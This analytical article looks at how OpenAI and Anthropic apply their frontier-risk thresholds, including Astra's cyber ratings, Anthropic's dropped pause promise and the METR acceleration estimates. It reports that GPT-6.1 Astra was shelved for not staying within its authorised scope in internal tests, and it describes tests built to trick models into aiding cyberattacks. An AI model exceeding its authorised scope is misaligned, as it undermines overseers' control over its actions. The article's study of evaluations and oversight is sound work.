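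The rating affected who could use Astra's strongest features and probably delayed its release, but did not prevent it. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to declaring that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk in 25 days. In one set of tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other safeguards to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI had not published a pass mark in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether 80% would also have been enough.

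### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 (MarketNews, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, 2026), when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. The protections are still in place, and Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them.

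Filters on biological questions are probably the best case for a lasting effect. They cost money and sometimes block legitimate scientists, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them weak. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed aggressive biological filtering among the decisions that showed the company's commitment to safety. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them. Anthropic's own policy required the filters, though fear of a disaster might have led the company to do something similar without it.

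The evidence is much weaker for the most demanding promise, which is to hold back a model until its risks are acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this unconditional promise in Version 3.0, published in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some former commitments became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will "strive to advance". Others, such as the ASL-3 protections, still apply regardless of what competitors do.

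Anthropic says it changed the rule because a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious and would apply to any company whose rivals had no similar rule. But it was just as true when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and the company says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it rewrote the rule before the rule had required a pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

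Some people never expected such policies to make developers pause voluntarily. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, one supporter of these commitments writes that he had always expected them to work by leading to regulation, and that he had generally discussed escape clauses too. A critic in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* had predicted that Anthropic would not pause in practice, but said the policy had helped spread similar ones to other developers.

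OpenAI has also changed its rules, and because it sets them itself, it could redefine "high risk" when one of its own systems qualifies. In April 2025 it moved persuasion outside its framework, so mass manipulation and disinformation no longer counted among its critical risks (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025).

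### A model held back without a named threshold

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, cites the model as an example of the company holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its "safety standards". It doesn't attribute the decision to a High or Critical rating.

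A threshold may have mattered indirectly. OpenAI requires Critical models to have safeguards against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its authority could have made it fail this requirement. But OpenAI had not said so, and a company does not need a capability threshold to withhold an unreliable model. The decision is therefore good evidence that alignment tests can affect a release, but only weak evidence that capability classes do.

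OpenAI seems to have concluded that thresholds are not enough. In August it said that it needed to go beyond the current framework, and that a revision would better account for the environments in which models operate. By November it was also using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and again before public release.

### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

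Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a rare case of a class changing almost in public. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible major cause. "Twice" means two normal years of progress in one year. In the policy's example, effective computing power grows 9 times in a normal year, from three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency. At double speed, it would therefore grow 81 times (9 × 9) in one year, not 18.

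The evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's progress using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Because the central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold and the range extends well below it, two careful assessors could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have done so already.

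On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company and the second is about one model.

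The July policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the research threshold. It is therefore unclear whether the requirement applies when the result is positive for the company but negative for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic also treats uncertainty differently than it did in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger protections simply because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold.

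The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models that autumn and delayed the main training of its next one by at least six weeks, to January. The company also announced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post.

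The wait addresses the danger behind the research threshold, but the July policy doesn't require it. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as first steps towards following the laws it proposes. The same evidence of acceleration may therefore have led to both the slowdown and the finding that the threshold was met. An internal document showing that Anthropic had intended to train or release a model on schedule, and changed the plan because of that finding, would be stronger evidence of the threshold's effect.

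### When tests can't rule out a threshold

A threshold is easiest to apply when models clearly fail the tests. Once a model passes every test, the results no longer show how capable it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra found two previously unknown flaws while taking that test.

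Neither test matches the Critical definition, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A perfect score on known flaws is reason to suspect that a model is Critical, but not proof. OpenAI therefore also relied on experts who tried the model on a real browser and operating system. Their judgement is more relevant to the definition than the test scores, but harder for others to reproduce.

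Failing a small test doesn't rule out a capability. A model that could solve one problem in seven would still fail all 20 problems in a test about 5% of the time, yet an attacker who ran it on hundreds of targets would often succeed. Better instructions or tools might also raise its success rate after the test. Developers can address this by applying safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a capability, but as models get better at the tests, more of them will be placed in the higher risk class, whether or not they belong there.

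### Companies that classify themselves

At both companies, the people who set the risk class of a model work for the business that wants to sell it. OpenAI's internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from competitors' models.

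Both companies also have legal reasons to follow their frameworks. OpenAI says it has published a separate document explaining how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. These legal reasons make it harder to credit the thresholds alone for any change in what the companies release, though a law that makes developers keep their published promises would also make the thresholds more effective.

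Outside evaluators can check some of this by running their own tests on a model with its safeguards switched off, trying to defeat the safeguards, and comparing the results with the written definition. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which helps readers compare the companies' promises but doesn't show whether the companies keep them. Anthropic plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review will not cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

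Evaluators depend on developers for access, which limits what they can tell the public. METR takes no payment for its work, but developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic removed parts of its report, and Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

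An evaluator with enough access could also test directly whether risk classes change releases. Before the dangerous-capability tests begin, the developer would give the evaluator its planned release date, access rules and safeguards, and say what it would change at each class. After the tests, the evaluator could compare this plan with what the developer did. If a model was classed as Critical and the developer kept the original date, access rules and safeguards, the class made no difference to the release.
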